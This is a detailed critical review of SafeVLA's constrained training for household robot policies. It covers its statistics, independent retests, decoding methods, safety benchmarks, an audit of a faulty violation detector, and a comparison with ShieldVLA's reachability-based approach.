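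As the theory predicts, the success rates in the table rise steeply at first and then barely at all. Loosening the constraint from 10% to 20% adds 4.3 points of success for 0.69 of extra cost, while loosening it from 20% to 50% adds 0.3 points for 4.06 of extra cost. At face value, an extra unit of cost corresponds to about 6 points of success in the first range and less than a tenth of a point in the second.

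These numbers favor the 20% budget, which Zhang and colleagues chose, but the 10% budget may be no worse. With 200 episodes per policy, a gap of 4.3 points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. At 10%, the robot succeeded exactly as often as FLaRe, with less than a tenth of its safety cost. I would want to see results for budgets of 5% and 2% before accepting that a useful home robot must commit two violations per episode.

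### Training without hazards

Zhang and colleagues argue that the hazards in Safety-CHORES matter as much as the training algorithm. To test this, they applied the same constrained training in simplified scenes without these hazards. The resulting policy had a cost of 5.01 on ObjNav, compared with 1.854 for SafeVLA, and succeeded in 64.5% of episodes instead of 86.5%. It did worse than the fixed-penalty variant of FLaRe on both measures.

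For a robot to learn to avoid hazards, its cost critic needs examples of violations, and ordinary scenes offer fewer of them. When Zhang and colleagues tested four other navigation policies, the policies' costs were between 2.4 and 4.9 times as high in Safety-CHORES as in three standard sets of scenes.

The experiment changed two things at once, because the simplified scenes lacked the added hazards and also had only one room, while ObjNav tests a robot in houses with several. Training in single rooms gives a robot no practice at going through doorways or searching a hall, which would explain much of the 22-point drop in success. It would also raise the cost, because a lost robot spends more steps bumping into things. Training in full-sized houses without the added hazards would separate the two explanations. The current result shows that the training houses matter a great deal, but not how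 much of the difference comes from the hazards.

### The most costly episodes

SafeVLA had no test episode with a cost above 10, while FLaRe's worst episode reached 358. Zhang and colleagues describe this as reducing the upper bound of unsafe behaviour to 1/35.

They present the result as covering all test episodes, but it almost certainly covers only ObjNav. SafeVLA's average cost on Fetch was at least 8.08. If no Fetch episode went above 10, at least 61% of them would need a cost above 5, and the robot would have to be about equally clumsy in nearly every house. The statistics they give for the same comparison also fit ObjNav. They report a correlation r and a p-value, which together determine the number of episodes n through

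t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

A correlation of r = −0.1793 with p = 0.01357 implies a sample size of about 189. That is more than the 171 episodes in PickUp or the 172 in Fetch, and far fewer than the 543 across all three tasks. It is close to the 200 in ObjNav, though about 11 episodes would be missing.

For ObjNav, constrained training removed the long tail of very high-cost episodes, even though the budget applies only to the average. This is probably because most of FLaRe's extreme costs came from the robot getting stuck. A cost of 358 in an episode of at most 600 steps means the robot was committing violations for much of the episode. Such episodes disappear once a policy learns to back away from a door after hitting it, and eliminating them is also the easiest way to lower the average.

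The worst cases remain unknown for Fetch, where the robot reaches between objects with its arm. The average cost fell by 73% to 85% in all four types of room (living room, bedroom, kitchen and bathroom). This is mildly reassuring, but Zhang and colleagues don't break the results down by house, so the robot could still be rougher in cramped homes.

### Is safety independent of success?

Zhang and colleagues claim that SafeVLA separates safety from task success, so that the robot stays safe even when it fails. On their project page, they make the stronger claim that its safety is "independent of task success". This would be valuable, since household robots will fail often.

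The statistical evidence is the correlation between an episode's cost and its success. For FLaRe, r is −0.3946 with a p-value of about 0.00000002, so failed episodes clearly tended to have higher costs. For SafeVLA, r is −0.1793 with a p-value of 0.0136. Zhang and colleagues judge both at the 1% level, and because 0.0136 is just above 0.01, they accept that SafeVLA's cost and success are uncorrelated.

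This conclusion doesn't follow. A p-value above the 1% threshold means only that the data failed to rule out a correlation of zero at that level. The correlation is significant at the more common 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval for r, about −0.31 to −0.04, excludes zero. With the same r and about 210 episodes instead of 189, the correlation would have been significant at the 1% level too.

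With a success rate of 86.5%, an r of −0.1793 means that SafeVLA's failed episodes had an average cost about half a standard deviation higher than its successful ones. For FLaRe, the difference is about one standard deviation. FLaRe's standard deviation is also much larger, so the absolute difference for SafeVLA is less than half that for FLaRe. About 25 of SafeVLA's 189 episodes failed, which is a small sample for any claim about how it behaves when it fails.

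The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that constrained training loosened the link between cost and failure without removing it. Some link is probably unavoidable because a failed search can last the full 600 steps, while a successful one often ends early. Even a robot with a constant chance of a violation per step would therefore have higher costs when it fails. Comparing cost per step would remove this effect.

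### Tasks the robot can't complete

The tests with practically impossible tasks are better evidence about how failure affects safety, because the policies succeeded in only 5% to 9% of episodes. SafeVLA's average cost in these tests was 2.20, not much higher than on ordinary ObjNav episodes, while FLaRe's was 71.68, nearly six times its usual cost. If failure made SafeVLA much more dangerous, its cost should have risen sharply too.

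Part of the difference comes from how long the robots keep trying. Zhang and colleagues write that SafeVLA explores cautiously for a limited time, and often mostly stops moving if it finds no way to complete the task. If FLaRe keeps going for all 600 steps, its cost of 71.68 is about 0.12 per step. At that rate, a robot that stopped after 18 steps would have a cost of about 2.2. SafeVLA surely moved for longer than that in many episodes, so it was probably more careful per step as well, but the published averages don't show how much of the difference comes from care and how much from giving up.

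A constrained policy should stop here, because once success is out of reach, further movement can't earn any reward and can only add cost. For a household, a robot that stops in the hall is also much better than the one in one of the published videos, where a policy trained without safety limits drives into a harpoon that points towards it and then tries to turn while still touching it.

A robot might also give up on tasks that are difficult but possible. SafeVLA showed no sign of this on the ordinary tasks, where its success rates were at least as high as FLaRe's. But in homes that look unlike the training houses, a robot might still mistake an unfamiliar but manageable task for an impossible one.

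### Changed appearance

Real homes differ from simulated ones in their wallpaper, lamps and furniture. To test the effect of such differences, Zhang and colleagues changed how the test houses looked. In one condition they varied the brightness, saturation and hue of the lighting. In another they recoloured floors, walls, doors, windows and ceilings, and in a third they gave objects and furniture new materials. A final condition combined all three changes.

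| Appearance | ObjNav success | ObjNav cost | PickUp success | PickUp cost | Fetch success | Fetch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.5% | 1.85 | 92.8% | 0.37 | 63.7% | 8.98 |
| Colour | 80.4% | 3.10 | 90.2% | 1.82 | 60.2% | 15.34 |
| Lighting | 83.3% | 2.49 | 92.8% | 0.69 | 60.5% | 8.52 |
| Materials | 83.9% | 2.98 | 91.6% | 0.64 | 65.3% | 8.24 |
| All three | 81.7% | 3.21 | 90.3% | 0.41 | 58.9% | 12.50 |

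Success held up well, falling by an average of 4.2 points on ObjNav and less on the other tasks, but safety held up less well. On average, cost rose by 59% on ObjNav and 24% on Fetch, and it more than doubled on PickUp, though from a very low level. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on safety as limited, and the robot was still far safer than FLaRe was under normal conditions. But on ObjNav, the robot met the cost budget of 2.32 under normal conditions and exceeded it under all four altered ones, including a change of wall color.

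The SafeVLA paper didn't test FLaRe with the changed appearance, so it isn't clear how much of SafeVLA's advantage remains. FLaRe's cost might have risen by a similar proportion, which would leave the advantage about the same.

Some of the differences between conditions are probably noise. On both PickUp and Fetch, changing only the colours led to a higher cost than changing the colours, lighting and materials together, which is hard to explain otherwise. Zhang and colleagues cite PickUp with all three changes as a case where the cost fell, but in their final figures it rose slightly, from 0.372 to 0.406. They probably kept the sentence from the first version of this comparison, where the normal PickUp cost was 1.196 and 0.406 would have been a decrease. The two values for normal conditions differ by a factor of three, so small differences in cost are weak evidence of a real effect.

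These changes affect only what the cameras show. The position of the furniture and the weight and slipperiness of objects stay the same, but a robot that moves into a real home faces changes in those too.

### Other starting policies and a single simulator

To check whether the result depended on some peculiarity of SPOC, Zhang and colleagues applied constrained training to the four other navigation policies: the existing systems EmbCLIP and Embodied-Codebook, and a version of each with the DINOv2 image encoder. They tested them in Safety-CHORES and in iTHOR, ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR, three standard sets of indoor scenes.

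Across the three standard sets, cost fell by 67% to 85% for every combination of policy and scenes. In ProcTHOR and RoboTHOR, the change in success ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 5.7. The twelve comparisons support the method more strongly than any single figure from the main experiment, because they all show similar reductions in cost, and lucky training runs would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

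However, the comparisons are not fully independent. The three sets of scenes all run in AI2-THOR, the simulator behind Safety-CHORES, as does DivScene, a more varied collection that Zhang and colleagues also used. They share the simulator's physics and its rules for detecting contact. If a robot learned to exploit a flaw in those rules, its cost would fall in every set of scenes. The test with garbled instructions has the same limitation, since it changes the robot's input but not the simulator.

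Working in one simulator let Zhang and colleagues hold the starting network, the houses and most training settings constant while changing how training handled cost, which would be impossible in 200 real homes. Their experiments are good evidence that constrained training causes a large drop in the violations that AI2-THOR counts. They don't show whether another team would measure the same drop, but Zhang and colleagues released their code, a trained network and evaluation results, so other groups can run the policy themselves.

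## Tests by other groups and the measurement of safe success

Nguyen and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, ran SafeVLA's policies in October 2026 while testing their own method. They used one network trained only for the task and one safety-aligned network, trained with the cost budget. Both ran on the same Safety-CHORES episodes: 160 of PickUp, 200 of ObjNav and 172 of Fetch.

### The retest

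| Task | Policy | Success | Cost | Average steps | Cost in the SafeVLA paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickUp | Task only | 89.4% | 1.66 | 42 | 7.08 |
| PickUp | Safety-aligned | 92.5% | 0.40 | 45 | 0.37 |
| ObjNav | Task only | 78.0% | 7.97 | 92 | 12.36 |
| ObjNav | Safety-aligned | 85.0% | 1.12 | 72 | 1.85 |
| Fetch | Task only | 48.8% | 15.05 | 134 | 43.36 |
| Fetch | Safety-aligned | 57.0% | 3.47 | 114 | 8.08 |

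On all three tasks, the aligned policy succeeded more often and had a lower average cost than the task-only policy. The sum of the three average costs, the measure behind SafeVLA's headline figure, fell by 80%, close to the original 84%. Across all 532 episodes, the aligned policy succeeded 78.2% of the time and the task-only policy 72.0%. If the episodes were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty, so this is better evidence of a real advantage in success than the original three-point gap.

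The aligned policy also had a lower cost after adjusting for average episode length, so stopping sooner does not fully explain why it is safer. On Fetch, its cost was 3.0 per 100 steps, compared with 11.2 for the task-only policy. On ObjNav, the figures were 1.6 and 8.6.

The absolute costs of both policies on Fetch were less than half of the original ones, and the task-only policy's cost on PickUp was less than a quarter of the original. Nguyen and colleagues offer no explanation. They don't identify their task-only network as FLaRe, so that comparison may involve two different networks, but this can't explain the aligned policy's drop from 8.08 to 3.47 on Fetch. Random variation also seems too small to explain it, because the aligned policy had a cost of 3.63 when they ran it again on the same 172 Fetch tasks. Longer episodes in the original tests would have given a stuck robot more time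 to accumulate costs, but Zhang and colleagues give no episode lengths in their results tables, so nobody can check this from the published numbers.

The retest makes it unlikely that SafeVLA's advantage came from a lucky evaluation. It doesn't show that a second training run would produce an equally good network, and it relies on the same simulator and definition of a violation.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the aligned policy on Fetch with inaccurate motors. They multiplied each movement by a random factor, usually within about 10% of 1. When the factor changed at every step, cost rose from 3.63 to 3.94. When it stayed the same for the whole episode, as with a badly calibrated wheel, cost rose to 4.72. Success fell by about three points in both cases. Some of this may be noise, but it makes sense that a constant error raises cost more than one that averages out.

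### Half of the successful fetches included a violation

In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues counted how many fetches the aligned policy completed without any violation. To copy the simulator's state mid-episode, they changed how it handles rendering and contact, and they limited episodes to 200 actions. They ran the policy alone and with three decoders, programs that can override its choice of action. VICS-G is their main decoder, VICS-R adds a short simulated look-ahead, and RCD is a simpler rule for comparison.

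| Aligned policy on Fetch | Success | Success without violation | Cost | Cost per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | 57.0% | 28.5% | 4.05 | 3.4 |
| With VICS-G | 58.7% | 27.9% | 3.23 | 2.7 |
| With VICS-R | 58.7% | 30.2% | 3.12 | 2.6 |
| With RCD | 40.1% | 28.5% | 1.44 | 1.4 |

With VICS-G, the robot fetched the object in 101 of 172 episodes, but only 48 of those fetches were free of violations. Without VICS-G, the policy made 98 fetches, 49 of them free of violations. In the ordinary simulator, the policy made 100 fetches, 53 of them free of violations, so the changes to the simulator don't explain the low share of violation-free fetches.

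A policy with about a fifth of the task-only policy's cost still did something unsafe in half of its successful fetches. This is possible because its training limits only the average cost. The violations were also spread very unevenly. If they fell on episodes at random, with an average of 4.05 per episode, fewer than 2% of episodes would have none, but at least 28.5% had none. Eliminating the worst episodes can therefore greatly lower the average without making many more fetches free of violations.

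Small risks add up, so longer fetch tasks are harder to finish without an incident. If the risk is the same at every step, a robot that finishes 90% of 119-step episodes without an incident can cause one on only about one step in 1,100. For 600-step episodes, the limit is about one step in 5,700.

A clean fetch is a strict standard, since one scrape against a door frame disqualifies an episode just as a broken vase does. But a household that uses the robot ten times a day would see violations in about half of the fetches it completes, and buyers could reasonably want to know that beforehand.

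### How the decoder re-ranks actions

VICS-G leaves the network's weights alone and changes only which action the robot takes. Its name is short for "viability-corrected sampling", in its generic version. The idea behind it is that an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a dead end, such as a narrow gap the policy won't get out of. Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive an ideal score for each possible action a after a history h:

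S*(a) = log π(a | h) + (reward and cost of the action itself) + log Z(a)

The first term reflects the probability the policy assigns to the action. In the simplest case, Z(a) is the probability that the policy will finish the task safely if it takes action a now. An action that makes safe completion impossible gets a score of minus infinity, whatever probability the policy assigns it.

Computing Z(a) would mean simulating many possible futures at every step, so VICS-G uses a cheap substitute:

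1. The policy picks an action in the usual way.
2. The decoder accepts it unless it repeats a move that just failed or caused a collision, ends the task too early, or breaks an explicit prohibition.
3. Otherwise, the decoder considers the policy's 12 most likely actions along with the original choice. It drops any that the policy considers far less likely than its favourite or that fail basic safety and feasibility checks.
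4. It scores the rest and switches to the best one if a final check allows it.

The practical score is

S(a) = log π(a | h) + ρ(a) + 0.1 z(a)

where ρ(a) penalises recent violations, repetition and failed retries, and z(a) stands in for the future. Most of z(a) is a further penalty for repetition.

Suppose the robot has tried to drive forward five times, the last attempt failed and incurred a cost, and no new objects have come into view. With the published coefficients, the z term multiplies the preference for turning over driving forward by about 3.6, while the ρ term multiplies it by about 260. In this case, the part of the score that represents the future has little effect, and the decoder is mostly applying the sensible rule that a robot shouldn't keep doing what just failed.

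In experiments, VICS-G lowered cost by 2% to 58% across all six combinations of task and policy, and changed success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a version that left out z, they found no clear effect of z on cost or violations in any setting. On ObjNav with the task-only policy, including z lowered success by three percentage points.

VICS-R comes closer to the theory. Once in the first 16 steps, it compares up to three actions by simulating four continuations of each, and picks the action that most often leads to a clean finish. The number of clean fetches rose from 48 to 52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). But a single comparison near the start of an episode is a weak test of the idea.

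All of these decoders also depend on information that a simulator provides directly, including safety costs, collisions and the distance to the target. A real robot would have to estimate these from its sensors.

### When a lower cost means an unfinished task

Robustness-constrained decoding (RCD) applies the ρ penalty at every step and has no check on when the robot may stop. In the main test on Fetch, it cut the aligned policy's cost from 3.47 to 1.74, a much larger reduction than VICS-G achieved. RCD would rank first on cost alone, but it also cut success from 57.0% to 36.6%.

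The formula for ρ may explain why success falls so far. Penalties for recent violations apply to every action except the two that end a task or subtask. After a failed move that hits a corner, these penalties make every other action about 90 times less attractive relative to stopping. VICS-G avoids this on Fetch by allowing the robot to stop only when the target is visible and, if the distance is known, within 1.2 metres.

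In one Fetch episode, the robot had to pick up a houseplant beside a book. With the policy alone, it grabbed the book and finished with a cost of 19. With VICS-G, it picked up the plant at a cost of 12. With RCD, it had the lowest cost, 3, but stopped with an empty gripper.

Episode length helps show how much of RCD's reduction comes from stopping early. With the task-only policy on Fetch, RCD shortened the average episode from 134 steps to 96. With the aligned policy, the average fell only from 114 to 108, but cost per 100 steps fell from 3.0 to 1.6, so stopping early doesn't explain all of the reduction.

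RCD looks better when judged by clean fetches than it does in Nguyen and colleagues' discussion. In the modified simulator, the policy made 49 clean fetches both with and without RCD, while RCD cut successful fetches with violations from 49 to 20. Someone who would rather go without a mug than have a glass broken to get it might well prefer RCD. In the ordinary simulator, however, RCD's caution reduced clean fetches from 53 to 44.

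Dividing cost by episode length has its own weakness, because a robot can improve its score by wasting time. A robot with two violations in 100 steps can halve its rate by standing still for another 100. Evaluators still need the total cost to detect this.

### Unsafe successes in other benchmarks

Unsafe task completion is common well beyond SafeVLA. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety measurements to two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks. It tested 24 policies. Despite its name, the benchmark comes from a different team and doesn't test the SafeVLA policy.

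Their tests cover eight kinds of violation, including a contact force above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. To keep the tested policies from influencing the limits, they took the limits from safety standards, hardware specifications and similar references. A test applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle when its task is to put the bottle in a wine rack.

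All fifteen policies with success rates above 90% on LIBERO violated a limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful episodes included a violation. The aligned policy's 50% on Fetch falls within that range, but the two benchmarks define violations so differently that the overlap may be a coincidence.

Policies that succeeded more often weren't reliably safer. On RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate, 81.9%, but only 50.1% of its episodes were free of violations, which put it sixth out of nine. The policy π0 had the smallest share of episodes that were both successful and unsafe, at 12.3%, mainly because it succeeded in only 32.4% of episodes. A policy can score well on this measure by failing, much as it can on total cost. The share of successes that are unsafe doesn't have this problem, but it excludes failed episodes.

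Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, deal with this by sorting every episode into one of four outcomes. They built 66 simulated tabletop scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects, and tested four policies in detail:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
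| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

The four policies fail safely at nearly the same rate, but they differ in how often they succeed safely and how often they fail unsafely. For OpenVLA-oft, 29% of failures were unsafe, compared with 54% for ACT. A success rate does not show this difference, and an average cost mixes failed episodes with successful ones.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that more capable policies are generally safer. The RoboCasa-365 results don't support this as a general rule, and neither do the results for FLaRe, which fetched objects far more often than SPOC but incurred three times the safety cost. The results may differ because Lyu and colleagues made avoiding hazards part of the difficulty of each scenario. Four policies are also too few to settle the question.

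Some violations may come from the task itself. Fan and colleagues found one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, where every policy broke a limit in every successful episode. Either the task can't be done without that contact or the limit is too strict. The same could be true of some Safety-CHORES fetch tasks, so 100% may not be a realistic target for safe success.

Severity needs a measure too, since a push of 201 newtons and an impact of 500 newtons both count as one violation of the 200-newton limit. Fan and colleagues score how far the worst violation in an episode goes beyond its limit:

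severity = min(1, excess over the limit / a fixed scale for that limit)

For contact force, the scale is 200 newtons, so a force of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and any force of 400 newtons or more scores 1. By this measure, π0 was the worst of the nine kitchen policies, despite having the fewest unsafe successes. Equal scores don't represent equal harm, because tilting a carried cup by 30 degrees also scores 1.

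They also found that excessive forces on LIBERO typically lasted one control step, while a displaced object typically stayed displaced for more than 40 steps. A cost that adds 1 for each step in violation would therefore be over 40 times higher for a nudged cup than for a hard impact.

Lyu and colleagues measure near misses by counting cost before the robot reaches a limit and recording how long it stays in the danger zone. In one episode, a robot successfully lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time too close to at least one hazard. For a robot working near people, this measure could be more informative than recording only collisions, but it depends on choosing a sensible width for the danger zone.

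### When the scoring program is wrong

All of these measures assume that the violation detector works. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) audited the detector used by VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard from a team that overlaps with SafeVLA's, and found that it didn't work. The audit covers only VLA-Arena, so it isn't evidence of a fault in Safety-CHORES.

One of VLA-Arena's tests checks whether an object has fallen by comparing its position with a stored reference. In some tasks, the program stored the reference before moving the object to its starting position. A separate mistake in handling rotations made the test more sensitive than intended. In other tasks, the reference was about 7 centimetres too high. Jiang ran the test with a robot that never moved, and the program reported that 87% of teapots and 100% of the objects in the second group had fallen.

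The program ran this test only when the robot succeeded, so policies paid a penalty for succeeding. A later revision of the program removed the false alarms and began charging for falls in failed episodes as well. Jiang scored the same recorded episodes of two policies, π0 and SmolVLA, with both versions:

| Average cost per episode | Old version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| π0, successful episodes | 7.08 | 0.39 |
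| π0, failed episodes | 0.34 | 6.96 |
| SmolVLA, successful episodes | 10.23 | 0.36 |
| SmolVLA, failed episodes | 0.37 | 23.71 |

For the same π0 behavior, successful episodes had about 20 times the cost of failed ones under the old version, while failed episodes had about 18 times the cost of successful ones under the revised version. Because π0 succeeded in 89% of its episodes and SmolVLA in 36%, the old version made π0 appear more dangerous overall (6.36 against 3.92), while the revised version made it appear much safer (1.08 against 15.3).

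Part of the remaining gap in cost between failed and successful episodes comes from their length. Failed episodes ran for the full 300 steps, while π0's successful ones took about 104. In the revised version, π0's failures accumulated about 18 times as much cost per episode as its successes, but only about six times as much per 100 steps.

The leaderboard still has a problem, because 26 of its 30 entries fit the pattern that the old version produces. Jiang doesn't treat the revised version as a valid measure of safety. He tried to check its tests against the judgement of two copies of an AI model. The copies agreed with the tests on about 93% of the material, but the main comparison was inconclusive. Two copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so people would still need to do this check.

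SafeVLA's claim to fail safely rests on comparing cost between successful and failed episodes, and that comparison reversed in VLA-Arena. A simple check would be to run Safety-CHORES with a robot that stands still, which should have a cost of zero. The critical-point test deserves particular attention because it pushes objects and then has to put them back where they were.

### What a study should report

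Success rate and average cost, the two measures in SafeVLA's main results, aren't enough to evaluate a household robot. The most useful addition is the number of episodes and the share that end in each of four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. For the aligned policy on Fetch, the published figures show 28.5% safe successes and 28.5% unsafe ones, but they don't divide the remaining 43% into safe and unsafe failures. They therefore don't distinguish episodes in which the robot fails without breaking anything from those in which it breaks something and then fails.

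Studies should also report average cost and episode length separately for successes and failures. This would show whether a low-cost policy is careful or just stops early, and whether its failures have higher costs because the robot is rougher or because the episodes last longer. Studies should break down costs by hazard and report some measure of the worst violation, since neither the four outcomes nor the average cost distinguishes a scuffed wall from a gas leak.

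Papers also need to define their terms explicitly. *ShieldVLA* counts an episode as a success only if it has no violations, so its "success rate" can't be compared with SafeVLA's. Finally, Jiang recommends publishing the version of the scoring program, the result of a test with a motionless robot, and a log of every violation in every episode. With these logs, other researchers can correct a faulty test or apply a stricter one without running the robot again.

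## Comparisons with other ways of making robot policies safe

Three other methods each differ from SafeVLA in a different way. ShieldVLA (September 2026) replaces the uniform weight on cost with a test of whether the robot can still stay safe. SafeDojo (June 2026) keeps the budget but trains the robot inside a learned video model. AEGIS (December 2025) leaves the policy as it is and corrects its actions while the robot moves.

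### ShieldVLA and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*ShieldVLA* makes two objections to SafeVLA. The first is that a limit on expected cost doesn't indicate whether the robot is currently in danger, so occasional serious violations can remain. The second is that a single multiplier penalises cost everywhere, which can make a policy too cautious even where nothing can go wrong. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raised the first objection earlier, arguing that limits on expected cumulative cost lack a rigorous definition of safety because a robot can be safe at one moment and still be unable to avoid a violation later.

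Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, identifies such states. It starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative during a violation. For a robot that only has to avoid furniture, ℓ could be the distance to the nearest piece minus a required clearance. Leaving discounting aside, the value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(sₜ) ]

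V(s) is the worst margin the robot will encounter from state s if it does its best to stay safe. The feasible set contains the states where V(s) is zero or more, from which some policy can avoid violations indefinitely. From any other state, every policy eventually leads to a violation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents learning the largest feasible set as a way to avoid choosing a cost threshold for each environment.

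Suppose the margins along a path are 3, 2, −1 and 4. They add up to 8, but the minimum is −1, so the path is unsafe however much clearance comes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up numbers over time and can't compute this minimum directly, a mismatch that *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also describes. ShieldVLA therefore uses a different update rule, the safety Bellman equation:

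Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ] }

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The minimum selects the worse of the current margin and the best value available from the next state. A low value therefore spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that led to the danger. Each round of updates reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge if the algorithm can store a separate one for every state and action. A neural network can't store them separately, and *ShieldVLA* acknowledges that its safety claims are empirical.

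Discounting limits how far ahead this value can show danger. Suppose the margin is 1 now, and in n steps it will unavoidably drop to −1 and stay there. The equation then gives a value of 1 − 2γ^n. At the γ of 0.99 that ShieldVLA uses for Safety-CHORES, this is negative when the violation is at most 68 steps away and positive when it is further away, so a robot 100 steps from a certain accident would count as safe. A non-negative value is equivalent to being able to stay safe indefinitely only as γ approaches 1, although *ShieldVLA* describes the two as equivalent.

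The short horizon probably matters little in Safety-CHORES. The household robot moves 20 centimetres at a time and can stop after any step, so few violations become unavoidable until just before they happen, apart from cases such as a knife that is already sliding off a table. By contrast, one of ShieldVLA's other test environments has a simulated car that always moves forward, so a collision can become unavoidable well before it happens. The case for reachability is weaker in Safety-CHORES because the critic mostly has to detect whether the policy's next few actions would cause a violation, which SafeVLA's cost critic also learns to predict.

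### The gate

ShieldVLA trains a safety critic to estimate Q from camera images. It keeps past steps in a buffer and learns from them repeatedly, which helps because violations are rare. The critic then decides what the policy learns from each step. If Q for the policy's preferred action is above a threshold δ (0.05 on Safety-CHORES), the step counts as feasible. The training loss is

L = ζ L_reward + β (1 − ζ) L_safety

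where ζ is 1 for a feasible step and 0 otherwise. On feasible steps the policy learns from task reward alone. On the others it ignores the reward and shifts towards actions that the critic rates as safer. Earlier reachability work had also learned separate behaviour for feasible and infeasible states, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*. Despite its name, ShieldVLA has no shield after training, when the robot runs the policy without the critic or the gate.

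The method still has a cost budget. After each round of training it updates β by

β ← β + 0.035 × (mean cost per episode − budget)

and keeps the result between 0.5 and 15. This is the update rule for SafeVLA's λ with different bounds, and the step size is the same. The budgets are 2.32 for navigation and 8.67 for Fetch, which are 20% of FLaRe's published costs. What has changed is where the coefficient applies, since β affects only the steps that the gate has flagged.

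### Costs from a vision-language model

SafeVLA needs a simulator that detects every violation. ShieldVLA gets its margins from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text:

1. The model rates each camera image from 0 to 1 on several hazards. For Safety-CHORES these are SafeVLA's five.
2. A weighted sum turns the ratings into a severity ρ. Dangerous equipment has a weight of 5 and blind spots a weight of 2, so this method includes the judgement about severity that SafeVLA's binary costs leave out.
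3. A logistic regression converts ρ into the probability that the image comes from an episode with a violation, P = σ(aρ + b).
4. The margin is −(aρ + b), which is positive when that probability is below one half.

A larger model also takes pairs of images that the ratings put in the wrong order and generates new questions to separate them. For Safety-CHORES, it generated questions about how obstructed the path ahead is and how close the nearest obstacle is.

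The resulting scores are only slightly better than guessing. Given one image from an unsafe episode and one from a safe episode, they rank the first as more dangerous 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly because the test labels every image from an unsafe episode as unsafe, including the harmless ones. The prompt may also contribute, because it includes a statement that the simulator has already detected a violation. If the same prompt accompanies every image, that statement is false for most of them.

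Replacing the vision-language scores with a plain signal for whether a collision had occurred made little difference to navigation. On Fetch, the collision signal raised safe success from 49% to 60%, but cost also rose, from 5.50 to 7.14. The scores helped a lot on two other tasks, one with a small wheeled robot and one with a reaching arm. For the household tasks, their main benefit is that nobody has to write a violation detector for every hazard. A Lagrangian method could also use such scores, as Tetteh and Fleming did in simulated driving.

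### ShieldVLA against SafeVLA

*ShieldVLA* reports these results over 200 episodes per task. VisionCBF is another method that learns safety from images.

| Policy | Nav safe success | Nav cost | Fetch safe success | Fetch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 45% | 13.2 | 15% | 14.1 |
| SafeVLA | 59% | 1.82 | 34% | 8.98 |
| VisionCBF | 24% | 1.22 | 18% | 6.34 |
| ShieldVLA | 68% | 1.44 | 49% | 5.50 |

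ShieldVLA's cost is 21% lower than SafeVLA's on Nav and 39% lower on Fetch. The gain in safe success on Fetch is convincing. If the episodes were independent, a 15-point gap would arise by chance about once in 500 times, and three ShieldVLA training runs differed by only a few points. The Nav results are less clear. The nine-point gap in safe success would arise by chance about 6% of the time. ShieldVLA's cost varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.23, while the gap in cost between the two methods was 0.38. SafeVLA has only one result per task.

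The abstract gives an average cost reduction of 57% over five environments. The reductions in the results table are 51%, 53%, 21%, 39% and 74%, which average about 48%.

The success rates are meant to count only episodes without a violation, but this may not be true of every row. The appendix defines success in the car environment as simply reaching the goal. The unconstrained policy's 45% and 15% are also very close to SPOC's ordinary success rates of 43.0% and 14.0%, and a policy with about 13 violations per episode seems unlikely to complete that many episodes without any. SafeVLA's figures probably measure safe success, because they are far below its ordinary success rates of 86.5% and 63.7%.

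The best defense of the Lagrangian approach is that SafeVLA stayed within its budget on navigation, with a cost of 1.82 against a limit of 2.32, and its training doesn't reward reducing cost further below the limit. When Zhang and colleagues halved the budget, SafeVLA's cost fell to 1.16, below ShieldVLA's 1.44, with an ordinary success rate of 82.2%. A fair test would set SafeVLA's budgets to ShieldVLA's costs, 1.44 on navigation and 5.50 on Fetch, and then compare safe success. The defense is weaker on Fetch, where SafeVLA's cost of 8.98 was slightly over its budget. But Nguyen and colleagues measured a cost of only 3.47 for SafeVLA's aligned policy on Fetch, so the two measurements of SafeVLA differ by more than SafeVLA's and ShieldVLA's costs do.

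SafeVLA applies λ to the cost advantage, not to the cost itself. In an empty hall, no action is much more dangerous than another, so with a well-trained cost critic the penalty nearly vanishes. The complaint about penalising cost everywhere is therefore overstated, although an inaccurate critic would still add noise in the empty hall, and a high λ would reduce the weight on the task.

One experiment separates the gate from the critic. On the small wheeled robot, *ShieldVLA* kept its critic and image scores but used them in a Lagrangian penalty:

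| Wheeled-robot policy | Safe success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| ShieldVLA's critic with a Lagrangian penalty | 33% | 7.8 |
| ShieldVLA's critic with the gate | 54% | 6.9 |

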